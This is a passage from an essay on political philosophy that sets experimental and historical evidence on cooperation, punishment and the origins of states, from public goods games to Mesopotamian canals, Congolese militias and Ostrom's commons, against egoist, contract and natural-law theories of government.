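One of Marwell and Ames's experiments fits this account badly. They told three sets of sixteen students that their group had so far invested 7, 48 and 88 per cent of its tokens respectively, and the students gave 43, 50 and 44 per cent. The samples were small, and the students could commit tokens before they heard the figure, so the replications deserve more weight.

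### Paying to punish

In some versions of the game, players see what the others gave and can then pay to reduce somebody's earnings. An egoist who will not meet the others again would never pay, because punishing costs him tokens and earns him none. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that players punished free riders heavily even when they had nothing material to gain by it. The further someone fell below the group's usual contribution, the more the others punished him. Such punishment is harder to reconcile with egoism than contributing is. A confused player may contribute because he expects to get back more than he gives, but he is less likely to think that he gets richer by paying to make a stranger poorer.

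But punishment is not always good for the group. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran comparable games with undergraduates in fifteen countries and found that in some places players also punished those who had contributed most. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, describe this "antisocial punishment" as most pronounced where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law are weak. In other experiments, which let people destroy some of another player's money, participants did so in about 29 per cent of decisions, according to the meta-analysis *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior*. Spite that brings no personal gain is as much a counterexample to egoism as generosity is.

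Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, studied when punishment leaves a group better off. Earlier researchers had usually changed one feature of the game at a time, but this team varied fourteen at once, including group size, the number of rounds and whether players could talk. They recruited 7,100 people to play under 360 sets of conditions and measured welfare on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything.

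In the first wave of experiments, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 per cent but lowered average welfare from 0.71 to 0.63, because both the punisher and the punished lose tokens. The effect depended on the conditions, with punishment raising welfare from 0.56 to 0.80 under some and cutting it from 0.78 to 0.44 under others. A second wave, with new conditions and several groups playing under each, produced a similar range of effects. The best single predictor of whether punishment would help was whether the players could communicate. A town whose residents are all willing to penalise free riders may therefore end up poorer than one where free riders go unpunished.

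People also seem to care about why someone punishes them. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, 3,099 participants decided whether to split $20 evenly with another person while a third party could punish them. They were less likely to split it evenly if the third party earned money by punishing. This may be because a penalty is weaker evidence of wrongdoing when the punisher profits from it. The result raises a doubt about Alchian and Demsetz's proposal, in which the watcher keeps whatever her monitoring saves, though masons who have agreed to her terms may resent her less.

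Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. In *Testing evolutionary theories of human cooperation via meta-analysis of microfinance repayment*, Foster, Postma and colleagues (2026) examined small loans that borrowers are jointly liable for as a group, which tempts each to let the others repay. Of the four mechanisms they compared, punishment had the strongest association with repayment. Kinship, reciprocity and freedom to choose partners gave mixed results. The studies they combined varied widely, and groups that punish defaulters may also differ from other groups in ways that affect repayment.

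### Cooperating with a computer

The case against egoism assumes players know that they earn the most by keeping their tokens. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) tested this in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* by having people play with computers, which gain nothing from anyone's generosity. The players divided into the same types as they do with human partners, and those who misunderstood the game cooperated more.

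The first studies of this kind had small samples. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) describes a much larger test at the University of Lausanne, in which 845 participants filled in a contribution table twice, once for human partners and once for computers. Participants read in the instructions that the computers would choose at random and that only the participant would earn anything.

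| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Gave more when the others gave more | 76% | 69% |
| Gave nothing at any level | 10% | 17% |
| Average contribution, as a share of tokens | 34% | 30% |

Someone who understands the game and cares about fairness should cooperate conditionally with people and give nothing to computers. Only 7 per cent of the participants did so. Another 9 per cent gave nothing to either, as egoists would, and 65 per cent cooperated conditionally with both.

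Contributions may also decline because players begin with a mistaken idea of what pays and correct it as they see their earnings. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West compared this explanation with altruism, using data from 237 published games, and found that learning fitted the data better. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* found that contributions fell most when players could see their own payoffs, whether or not they could also see what others gave. More than half of its participants admitted that they were trying to make as much money for themselves as possible.

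Some researchers reply that people treat computers as if they were human. In a prisoner's dilemma reported in *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, participants cooperated about as often with a computer as with a person but defected more often against a roulette wheel. But they did not know how the computer chose. The Lausanne participants knew that their computer chose at random, which should have made it seem much more like the wheel.

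A more direct reply is to explain the game better. In *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) gave ninety-three students in Munich the usual instructions, but also told about half of them that giving nothing would earn them the most whatever the others did, and why. Two thirds of these students were still conditional cooperators, compared with 60 per cent of the rest. Over ten rounds they gave an average of 7.5 tokens out of 20, while the others gave 9.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study was too small to rule out a moderate effect of confusion, and the students who had read the explanation did not answer test questions significantly better. But they still gave more than a third of their tokens after reading that it would cost them money.

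Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, went further by requiring players to answer a set of control questions correctly before playing. By their measure, no more than 4 per cent of the players then misunderstood the game. Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, pointed out that 74 per cent of the players in one of these experiments failed a different question, which asked whether the most profitable contribution in a round depends on what the others give (it does not). They also cited a study in which about 40 per cent of 2,042 people misunderstood the game even after passing a quiz. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, added that Wang's team had no comparison group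 with fewer questions, so nobody can tell whether the extra questions reduced confusion.

The critics have shown that a contribution table is a poor measure of how many people care about fairness, but not that only 7 per cent do. Stopping at a red light on an empty road is no evidence that a driver doesn't care about pedestrians. Similarly, the 65 per cent who cooperated with both people and computers may include confused egoists, fair-minded people who were equally confused, and people who followed a familiar rule without working out whether it applied.

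Wang and colleagues favour the last of these explanations for contributions to computers. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* gives it some support, reporting that people who play a game only once do not give significantly more when each contribution does the group more good. Someone who weighed the benefits to others against the money she gave up should give more. Fehr and Schmidt's model also predicts more contributions, because a weaker dislike of being ahead would then be enough to make someone contribute. Someone who thinks that a decent person gives about half has no reason to change the amount.

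### Seventy dollars or a hundred

A simpler game, in which players don't have to calculate a return on tokens, leaves less room for confusion. For *Homo cooperans* (2026), Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva, Felix Chopra and Armin Falk put one choice to 101,123 people in representative samples from 125 countries. Each participant was paired with a stranger from the same country and could take either $100 or $70. If both took $70, the researchers gave $400 to fight global warming (University of Bonn, *Most people cooperate*, 2026). The smaller sum was chosen by 69 per cent of participants.

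The average participant expected only 47 per cent of others to cooperate, when 69 per cent did. In Germany 86 per cent cooperated, though people there expected fewer than half to. A participant who expects 47 per cent to cooperate gives up $30 for what she sees as a 47 per cent chance of a $400 donation, so cooperating makes sense to her if she values each donated dollar at about 16 cents or more. If she knew the true figure, 11 cents would be enough. Mild concern for other people can therefore produce a lot of cooperation, and pessimism can prevent some of it. When the researchers told a random group of participants that most people in the world regard climate change as a serious problem, the group expected more cooperation and cooperated more.

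The result is strong evidence that most people are not egoists, although the researchers paid only some of the participants, and a few may have wanted to look good in a survey. It is less clearly evidence of attachment to a community because, although the participants' partners were fellow citizens, the donation mainly benefited distant people they would never meet.

Cooperation also varied greatly from place to place. In an earlier analysis of more than 50,000 of the participants, Andre and colleagues reported national rates from 28 to 92 per cent. Joseph Henrich's team had already run bargaining and contribution games in fifteen small-scale societies. Behaviour varied widely, and in none of the societies did people behave as the selfish model predicts. In the seven where the team ran public goods games, cooperation varied with how much people traded in markets and how much their livelihoods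 depended on working together. But a meta-analysis of more than 1,500 studies found no significant differences between societies. Most of those studies used students, most took place in Western countries, and their rules varied, so the single game played in 125 countries is probably the better guide.

Some of the national patterns are awkward for both camps. People in countries with more individualistic values cooperated more with strangers, which is hard to reconcile with the complaint that individualism dissolves social ties. People in countries with a history of tight kinship cooperated less. Aristotle described the city as growing out of households and villages, but these data suggest that family loyalty doesn't simply extend to a whole country. Hume's example of a father who takes his neighbour's corn for his hungry children fits the data better. Cooperation was also higher where courts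 and officials were more reliable. An individualist might say that good institutions make it safer to trust strangers, and a natural lawyer that trustworthy people build good institutions. Andre and colleagues do not claim to know which came first.

### From motives to government

If every householder by the river were a conditional cooperator, they might need only a meeting at which each could see that the others were ready to pay. Good motives can therefore make a compulsory tax less necessary, as some anarchists have hoped. But the experiments found a mixture of people, which makes the case for a tax stronger. A few free riders can lower everybody else's contributions, and a tax that makes them pay protects the others' willingness to contribute. An individualist can accept this argument without changing much. He gives up egoism but keeps the rational-choice model, and describes government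 as a device that mostly fair-minded people would have reason to set up.

The variation between countries does not show whether such a device is natural. If people have to learn political life as they learn virtue, as Aquinas thought, one might expect cooperation rates to vary as they do, from 28 to 92 per cent, since some societies educate people better than others. But Hobbes also held that education makes people fit for society. The evidence would favour Aquinas only if it showed that people who learn to cooperate are completing something in their nature, which a count of who takes $70 cannot show.

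Natural-law theorists can use the experiments to meet one objection. If people could act only for their own gain, it would be pointless to tell them that the common good gives them a reason to act. Fehr and Gächter's punishers and the people who took $70 make it hard to believe that people are so limited. But being able to act on a consideration doesn't make it a good reason. The players who punished generous contributors also acted on a motive other than gain, and no natural-law theorist would say that they ought to have done so, or that a householder owes less towards the flood wall if she lives in a country where only 28 per cent cooperate. The theorist might agree, though, that she would be foolish to start building alone.

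The experimenters also fixed in advance what each contribution would achieve, so the players had no rival plans to disagree over. Simon and Finnis based much of their case for authority on such disagreement. The dormitory experiment came closest to allowing it, because residents would have had to agree on a party, a hi-fi or something else. Marwell and Ames recorded how much the students gave, but not how they would have chosen.

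## How governments in fact arose

Nearly all the players in these experiments had grown up under governments, so their choices cannot show how governments began. Aristotle described households growing into villages and then a city. Contract theorists described an agreement to solve a shared problem, and Olson described conquerors who settled down to collect taxes. These accounts lead to different predictions about where governments first appeared and what the earliest ones looked like.

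| If governments arose by | They should appear where | The earliest ones should resemble |
|---|---|---|
| Growth from households | Related families live close together and multiply | Enlarged families, led by the heads of kin groups |
| Agreement | People need works that no single village can supply | Councils that organise the work and collect its cost |
| Conquest and taxation | Wealth is easy to find and seize, and people cannot easily leave | Armed collectors who protect whatever they can tax |

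These processes can occur together. A conqueror may dig canals so that his subjects produce more for him to tax, and families who agree to dig a canal may later come to be ruled by the people who manage it.

Some philosophical claims depend on this history more than others. Locke thought that rightful government needs actual consent, so a record of conquest counts against most governments' right to rule. Olson's view that conquerors were the first enforcers is itself a historical claim. Finnis's farmer, by contrast, owes obedience because of what the legal system does now, and would owe it even if bandits had founded the state. A hypothetical contract, such as Buchanan and Tullock's, concerns what people would accept, so it needs no founding meeting. But people would accept a government only if they expected to be better off with it, so evidence about people who lived without governments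 is still relevant.

### When the rivers moved

Around 2850 BC the rivers of what is now southern Iraq broke through their banks and formed new beds, typically thirty to forty kilometres away. Too little rain fell there for farming, so people beside the dry beds could move, become herders or bring water by canal. A canal that long would cross the land of several communities.

*The Economic Origins of Government* (Allen, Bertazzini and Heldring, 2023) uses this event to test two competing explanations. New states should appear where the river had left if people formed governments to organise joint work, but where there were still harvests if elites formed them to seize crops.

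They divided the plain into 1,374 squares, each five kilometres across, and used archaeological surveys to trace settlements, canals and public buildings through five periods between 3900 and 2700 BC. They then compared changes in the squares that lost their river with changes in the others. This method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, as they had in the earlier periods.

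| Outcome | Change where the river left | Average over all five periods |
|---|---|---|
| The square belonged to a state | +14 percentage points | 6% |
| A canal ran within five kilometres | +12 | 28% |
| The nearest city had a defensive wall | +11 | 14% |
| The nearest city left clay tablets, which mostly record tribute | +21 | 19% |

The first increase came entirely from new states, not from the expansion of old ones. It was 22 points where villages lay along the slope of the plain, so that one canal could serve several of them, and about zero where each village would have needed its own canal. We would expect this pattern if people formed states because they had to share a canal.

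An extractive theory can explain some of this too. A farmer on a river bank draws his own water, but a farmer on a canal depends on whoever controls its upper end. That person can demand tribute from every village below, most easily where the villages lie in a line. The historian Karl Wittfogel argued that states with large irrigation networks become repressive for a similar reason. The evidence is also more limited than the number of squares implies, because the comparison rests on one change in the rivers and a handful of new states. Allen and colleagues found that canals also followed later river shifts, but by then established states governed most of the plain.

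Their evidence about how the first states worked supports Aristotle in one respect. Before states existed, extended kin groups called lineages settled disputes and carried out local works. The new governments copied this structure on a larger scale. The head of the ruling lineage, the *lugal* or "big man", dealt with the heads of the other lineages, who still directed their own people. In the surviving tablets from the area, the word *lugal* appears only after the rivers moved. So these governments grew out of kinship, as Aristotle's account suggests, though apparently to solve the kind of problem that contract theorists describe. Aristotle's claim that ruling a city differs in kind from ruling a household fits these states less well.

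Even if governments began cooperatively, they would not necessarily have stayed that way. According to historians, the assemblies that had shared in decisions declined and slavery took on a larger role around 2000 BC.

### Grain and cassava

Cassava farmers can leave the roots in the ground until they want to eat them, and the roots rot soon after harvest, so a tax collector finds little worth taking. Wheat farmers have to harvest everything within a short season and store enough for the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and where to look.

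Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that this difference explains why some farming regions developed states and others did not. In their account, a collector can take grain even from farmers who have no surplus. The population then shrinks, each remaining farmer has more land and produces more, and the ruler lives on the extra grain. The older theory they dispute held that farming first produced a surplus, which then fed rulers and soldiers.

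They tested the idea on more than 1,200 societies in the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a catalogue of peoples whom observers described mostly in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. It records how many levels of authority each society had above the local community. Rulers may have made people grow grain, so if grain growers had more hierarchy than others, the hierarchy could have come first. The researchers therefore used only the part of crop choice that climate predicts, based on estimates of how many more calories a place could yield from grain than from roots.

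Growing mainly cereals raised hierarchy by about one level, roughly the difference between a tribe and a small chiefdom, or between a large chiefdom and a state. Once Mayshar and colleagues accounted for this, the productivity of the land made no clear difference, and root-growing societies were about as hierarchical as societies that did not farm. They found a similar pattern across 159 present-day countries after Columbus, when crops crossed the Atlantic in both directions. Hierarchy increased where the new crops gave grain a greater advantage over roots, but not where they only made the land more productive. Cook, Duprey and colleagues reran the original analysis with the materials supplied and got almost the same estimates, so at least the calculations are sound.

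Stored grain attracts bandits as well as tax collectors, and a farmer with a full granary has a reason to want a guard, so states did not necessarily begin as theft. In the researchers' model, farmers are better off under a ruler who cares only about revenue than they would be among bandits. The researchers say their theory does not depend on whether rulers are kind or selfish, and they offer no evidence about how common bandits were. Their results therefore help explain where people could support a government, but not whether the farmers would have agreed to support one.

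Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation and writing*, placed hundreds of societies on a family tree of the world's languages and estimated the order in which they developed states and the practices named in the title. Irrigation and other intensive farming were as likely to result from states as to cause them. Grain was more consistently connected with states. Writing was more likely to emerge in societies that already collected taxes, as one would expect if people adopted it to keep tax records. The researchers warn that a causal reading depends on the assumptions of their model, and that some of their samples were small.

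According to the blog post *The Origins of States*, David Schönholzer and Pieter François find that states typically arose in rich environments that people could not easily leave, and that neither the type of crop nor imposition by elites explains their rise. The post praises their paper but objects that a choice between coordination and compulsion leaves out slaves and concubines. This objection applies to the whole debate, because the same city could have been a voluntary association for the men who debated in its assembly while the people those men had captured were held there by force.

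### Armed men and the price of coltan

Researchers have studied people who recently did work similar to that of the first tax collectors. In the 1990s the government of the Democratic Republic of the Congo lost control of much of the country's east, and armed groups moved in. According to Olson's theory, such groups should settle down as "stationary bandits" wherever taxing people brings in more than plundering them.

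Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, tested this with two rises in mineral prices that the armed groups had not caused. In 2000 manufacturers rushed to buy coltan, an ore used in a new games console, and its price rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006. Porters carry coltan in sacks of up to 75 kilograms, so a few men at a roadblock can tax it. A miner typically gets no more than ten grams of gold from a day's work, which he can hide by swallowing it.

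Surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages to reconstruct events there and at 411 mining sites since 1995. When coltan became valuable, attacks increased, and armed groups then settled at the mines, taxed the output and provided security. When gold became valuable, the groups settled instead in the villages where miners spent their earnings. There the groups sold work permits, taxed food markets and set up offices to collect the money. Sánchez de la Sierra estimates that a doubling of the coltan price raised an index of control, taxation and protection at the mines by 0.16 standard deviations, a modest effect. For gold, the corresponding effect in the villages was 0.33 standard deviations.

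Some groups went much further. By 2017 one militia was taxing 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It held censuses, ran monopolies in beer and cigarettes, punished theft and had its own anthem.

This is strong evidence that people can build much of a state in order to take other people's money. Whether the villagers gained depended on who was in charge. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by livestock purchases, weddings and the arrival of new residents. Villages did better under militias from the region, and under army units running illegal protection rackets, than with no stationary bandit. They gained nothing detectable from groups that represented outsiders. This is some evidence against Hobbes's view that almost any sovereign is better than none.

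In the villages where the surveyors asked about legitimacy, households called village militias legitimate in 75 per cent of cases and the larger regional militias in only 20 per cent, even though the regional militias accounted for most of the measured benefit. A natural-law theorist who bases authority on service to the common good would have to say either that these villagers were mistaken or that useful service is not enough to confer authority. The second is more plausible, because a group can raise livestock purchases and still treat people unjustly.

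Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues report in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* that when a military operation in the same region stopped rebels from levying taxes, the rebels turned to plundering the people they had taxed, much as Olson's theory predicts. But all these groups already knew what a state was. The militia with the anthem, for example, used tax tokens like those of the Belgian colonial government. These groups' conduct is therefore better evidence of how people rebuild a state than of how the first states arose.

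### Foragers who restrain their leaders

For most of human history, people lived by hunting and gathering. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that small foraging groups are usually egalitarian because their members work to keep them that way. He thought people tend to dominate others when they can and resent being dominated. In a small group, those who resent a bully can combine against him. They may start by mocking him or ignoring his orders. If that fails, they may leave him behind, and in extreme cases they kill him.

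Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, whom Richard Lee studied, custom requires a successful hunter to belittle his kill, while his companions complain that it is hardly worth carrying home. Lee also recorded how one community ambushed a man who had killed several people. The men shot him with poisoned arrows, and after he died the women joined them in stabbing his body with spears. Everyone shared responsibility for the killing, whereas Jacques Clément alone bore the risk of killing Henry III.

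These groups punish offenders without a sovereign, which Hobbes thought people could not reliably do. They also undermine any simple argument that human impulses lead to government, since the impulse to resist a ruler seems as widespread as the impulse to become one. A follower of Yves Simon could say that the !Kung already have authority, because the group makes decisions that bind its members even though nobody holds an office. Simon's pioneers, who governed themselves only while they were meeting, were in much the same position.

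Boehm's evidence comes from recent foragers, many of whom live on land that farmers did not want. Other foragers, such as the salmon-fishing peoples of North America's north-west coast, had chiefs and slaves. These peoples dried and stored their fish, so they fit the theory about grain better than they fit the picture of foragers as natural equals.

### Whether life without a state was worse

Hobbes's argument depends on the premise that life without a sovereign is so bad that anyone would accept one. In *Prehistoric Myths in Modern Political Philosophy* (2017), Karl Widerquist and Grant McCall complain that philosophers have repeated this premise for centuries without testing it. They argue that if a theory is meant to justify the state to each person, the worst-off people in states, and not just the average person, must do at least as well as people in small stateless societies. A man who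 sleeps in a doorway in a rich city and is moved on by the police every night may well be worse off. Widerquist and McCall conclude that the premise is false of existing states, though a state could make it true by treating its poorest people better.

The best evidence against them concerns violence. Lawrence Keeley estimated in *War Before Civilization* (1996) that the small-scale societies he surveyed lost an average of about 0.5 per cent of their people to war each year. At that rate, a population of 1,500 would lose seven or eight people a year. Lee counted twenty-two killings among about 1,500 !Kung in fifty years, or fewer than one every two years. Even this rate, about 29 per 100,000 people a year, is several times the homicide rate in the United States today.

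The estimates differ so much partly because they describe different kinds of society. Many of Keeley's societies were farmers with land to fight over, and some fought their recorded wars after Europeans had arrived with guns and new goods. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) looked only at mobile foragers and found 148 lethal incidents in twenty-one societies. In more than half of the incidents, one person had killed one other, usually in what was closer to a private quarrel than a war. Widerquist and McCall accept that stateless societies have generally been more violent than most present-day states, but they deny that the violence was always intolerable, and the !Kung figures support them.

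A defender of Hobbes can answer that foragers are the wrong comparison, because Hobbes was writing about civil war and billions of people could not live by hunting and gathering. If a modern country lost its government, its citizens would probably live more like people in eastern Congo than like foragers in the Kalahari. This is a good reason not to let a government collapse, but it gives much less support to the claim that people without governments had always been desperate for one.

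### Whether states are too recent to be natural

Human beings have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and states for little more than 5,000, less than 2 per cent of that time. *Crop cycles and hierarchy* (2022), citing the political scientist James Scott, estimates that most people lived outside centralised government until about the seventeenth century. A critic may say that states can hardly belong to human nature if people did without them for so long.

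An Aristotelian can reply that a natural end may arrive late. Puberty, for example, takes a decade or more to arrive and is still natural. But puberty comes to every healthy child without anyone inventing it, and it completes one individual's development. A forager of 20,000 years ago was already an adult who raised children and judged disputes, rather than an immature citizen, though she died long before any city existed.

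Writing is a better comparison. It is about as old as the state, people have to learn it, and it plausibly extends a capacity for language that everyone has. This is close to Aquinas's view that political society is natural in the way virtue is. But almost any valuable invention, including printing and anaesthetics, could be called natural in this sense. To distinguish the state from these, an Aristotelian needs an account of the good life that already gives politics a special place, and archaeology can't provide one.

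The reply also makes the claim very hard to test. If a natural end can arrive at any time, every stateless society can count as one that has not reached it yet. A defender who wants evidence to matter has to say in advance what would count against the claim. One possible test is whether peoples with no contact formed states independently. They did in Mesopotamia, China, Mexico and Peru, among other places, but the theory that rulers follow storable food can also explain this. Another is whether people who are free to leave tend to stay. The evidence here is less favourable. Allen and colleagues suggest that moving away was often more attractive than forming a state, and Schönholzer and François connect early states with having nowhere else to go.

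The Aristotelian may object that people were fleeing bad rulers, not political life. Aristotle valued taking part in governing, and most early states gave most of their subjects no part in it. By that standard, a !Kung camp arguing over what to do about a killer is more political than a Babylonian village delivering its barley. The recent origin of states therefore does not refute the claim that human beings need to deliberate and make binding decisions together. But people met that need without a state for most of their history. To show that they also need a government with officials and taxes, a natural-law theorist has to argue that thousands of strangers cannot manage their common affairs as a camp does. Hume made that argument without supposing that government completes anyone's nature.

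## Which remedies work when a group shares a resource

Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but that a thousand people could not. Many groups that share a pasture, a forest or a fishery fall between these numbers. They are too large to rely on friendship, but small enough for members to recognise who is using the resource.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the ecologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to everyone. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it, while all the herders share the loss of grass. Each herder therefore keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. According to Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, William Forster Lloyd, a political economist at Oxford, used similar reasoning in 1832 to explain why cattle on English commons were "so puny and stunted".

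### Four prescriptions for one pasture

Hardin called his remedy "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon". He later wrote that the only alternatives to an open commons were private enterprise and socialism. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) used a simple game to examine the case for an outside enforcer. Two herders share a meadow that can feed a limited number of animals. The table shows one herder's profit with no enforcer, with an official who fines every overgrazer 2 and makes no mistakes, and with an official who judges each herder correctly only 70 per cent of the time.

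| Enforcement | Herder's choice | Neighbour keeps to the limit | Neighbour overgrazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Keep to the limit | 10 | −1 |
| None | Overgraze | 11 | 0 |
| Perfect | Keep to the limit | 10 | −1 |
| Perfect | Overgraze | 9 | −2 |
| 70% accurate | Keep to the limit | 9.4 | −1.6 |
| 70% accurate | Overgraze | 9.6 | −1.4 |

An official who always fines the right herders solves the problem. One who is right only 70 per cent of the time, and sets the fine at 2, leaves the herders in a prisoner's dilemma and, if both overgraze, makes them poorer than they would be without him. Before fines, a herder always gains 1 by overgrazing. If the fine is F, and the official fines overgrazers with probability y and honest herders with probability x, the fine deters overgrazing only when F(y − x) is greater than 1. With a fine of 2, an official who is equally accurate about overgrazers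 and honest herders must therefore be right more than three quarters of the time. Raising the fine to 5 would make the official who is right 70 per cent of the time effective, but each honest herder would then lose an average of 1.5 a season to mistaken fines.

Private ownership would divide the meadow in half, so that each herder bears the damage done by his own extra animals. Ostrom points out that rain may fall on one half this year and the other half next year. The herders would then need fences and some kind of insurance, whereas a shared meadow already spreads the risk. Some shared resources, such as shoals of fish, cannot be fenced at all.

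A herders' association could apply Olson's idea of selective incentives by offering cheap veterinary care only to members who keep to the limit. This may work if members value the care enough, though someone would still have to count the animals to check that members comply.

In Ostrom's alternative, the herders write their own contract and hire someone to enforce it. Both must agree, so either can veto unfair terms, and in her game the contract is worth having as long as each pays less than 10 for enforcement. Unlike a distant official, the herders already know the meadow and can see each other's animals. A court may still have to uphold the contract, so the state keeps a supporting role, much as the principle of subsidiarity recommends.

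### Counting cows in Törbel

Ostrom looked for evidence in case studies, because anthropologists, historians and foresters had written thousands of them but seldom read work outside their own fields. She and her colleagues at Indiana University kept the studies that drew on long fieldwork and described the resource, its users, their rules and the results. She compared institutions that had lasted more than a century with others that had failed or seemed fragile.

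One lasting case is Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people that the anthropologist Robert Netting studied. The villagers own their grain plots, gardens and hayfields privately, but they own the high summer pasture, the forests and the waste land in common. Villagers formed an association in 1483 to regulate the common land. A rule of 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed through the winter, so the amount of hay he can store limits his herd.

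The rule is also easy to enforce. Herdsmen look after all the cows together and make cheese from the milk. Somebody has to count the cows anyway, because each family's share of the cheese depends on how many it sent. The official who fines offenders keeps half of each fine. Cattle owners meet every year to choose officials, and they contribute labour or fees to maintain paths and barns, usually in proportion to the number of cows they have.

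Netting's history shows that the villagers kept common ownership even though they knew the alternative. They had used private and common ownership side by side for at least five centuries, and they kept common ownership for land that has low and unreliable yields per acre and is useful only in large areas. This is good evidence against dividing every pasture. Haller and colleagues describe similar Swiss organisations that have managed pastures and forests for several centuries.

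Törbel kept its common pasture in good condition, but not everyone in the village could use it. A newcomer who bought land there gained no right to the pasture. Late marriage, celibacy and emigration also kept the number of users down until the nineteenth century. A natural-law theorist who admires the arrangement still has to ask whether it was fair to the people who left or could never join.

The same institutions have had to adapt as labour has become more expensive. Ostrom reports that Swiss villages which require unanimity to change their rules have adjusted more slowly than the others, as Buchanan and Tullock's account of bargaining costs predicts.

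### Eight principles and their record

The lasting institutions had no specific rule in common. For example, some Swiss villages allocate grazing by winter hay, others by the amount of meadow a farmer owns. Ostrom therefore proposed eight more general "design principles", which she called speculative. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested them on 91 studies, which included 77 cases detailed enough to analyse separately. It split three of the principles in two. The table shows how many cases succeeded with and without each principle, excluding cases that gave too little information.

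| Design principle | Successes where it held | Successes where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| 1b. The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| 2a. The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 2b. Users' benefits are in proportion to what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most users can take part in changing the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
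| 4a. Somebody monitors the users and the resource | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
| 4b. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| 5. Penalties depend on how serious the offence is | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| 8. Larger systems organise their work in several layers | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

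Groups succeeded in 27 of 28 cases when the monitors answered to the users, but often failed when the monitors answered to somebody else. The evidence for organising in layers is the weakest and could more easily be due to chance.

The 31 studies that never mentioned Ostrom's principles supported them at least as well as the 60 that did, which suggests that the support doesn't come only from researchers who already admired her. It is harder to tell whether following the principles causes a group to succeed. Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre found that Indian villages with forest guards had worse forests, probably because villagers hire guards when a forest is already in trouble. Similarly, a group may stop settling its disputes because the fish have gone.

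Critics also think the principles are too rigid. For example, herders in the Sahel negotiate access to overlapping grazing areas as conditions change, so a fixed boundary might harm them. In a district of Zimbabwe, villagers preferred long discussions to penalties, and the village that managed its water best was also notable for its parties. Cox and colleagues accept that the list is incomplete and think the principles make success more likely but don't guarantee it.

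### Why both sides claim Ostrom

Ostrom's explanation of monitoring should appeal to an individualist because it relies on self-interest. About a hundred fishers at Alanya in Turkey draw lots each September for named fishing spots. Each boat moves one spot east every day through January and one spot west every day after that, so everyone gets a turn at the best places. A fisher who takes a good spot out of turn will meet the fisher whose turn it is, who has every reason to object. Monitoring takes no extra effort, because the fisher whose turn it is was going there anyway. By watching the others, a user also learns whether they are following the rules, which he needs to know before deciding whether to keep following them himself.

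Ostrom, however, describes people as "fallible, norm-adopting individuals", not egoists. In her theory, they keep a rule as long as enough others do. In *A behavioral perspective on the governance of common resources*, Janssen concludes from forty years of case studies and experiments that a theory of selfish, rational actors cannot explain what such groups achieve, and that the explanation must include trust, reputation and social norms.

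An incident in the Japanese village of Hirano shows how calculation and norms can mix. A watchman patrolling the closed common land found thirty people cutting poles, including the heads of leading households. They thought the headman had set the opening date too late and that their vegetables would die without the poles. Watchmen normally fined offenders in cash and sake and kept the proceeds, but this time the offenders made a donation to the village school. They had put their crops before the rule, but the village treated them as members who disagreed with a decision, not as thieves.

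Ostrom argues that norms alone are not enough. If they were, villages would not have put so much effort into guards and fines for centuries. This counts against the egoist and also against a natural-law theorist who expects a shared understanding of the common good to be sufficient. Subsidiarity fits her last two principles well, but Pius XI thought violating it was unjust, whereas Ostrom's evidence shows only that violating it often works badly. If a ministry learned to run the pasture better than the herders, her evidence would give no reason to stop it.

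Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, had members of 49 groups that manage forests in Ethiopia play a public goods game, and asked how much time they spent on patrol. Groups with more conditional cooperators had forests in better condition, and patrols were one of the main ways these cooperators enforced the rules. This supports the laboratory finding that conditional cooperation is a real motive, since confusion about the game would hardly explain why a group's forest is in better condition. The study does not show whether cooperative people improve a forest or a well-run forest makes people more willing to cooperate.

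Rustagi's follow-up, *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, takes account of differences that existed before the groups formed. It finds that forests did best where groups had both formal rules and cooperative values, and that neither was enough alone.

### Choosing to be punished

People who set up an enforcer face the free-rider problem again. Experiments in which players choose their own institutions test how serious that problem is.

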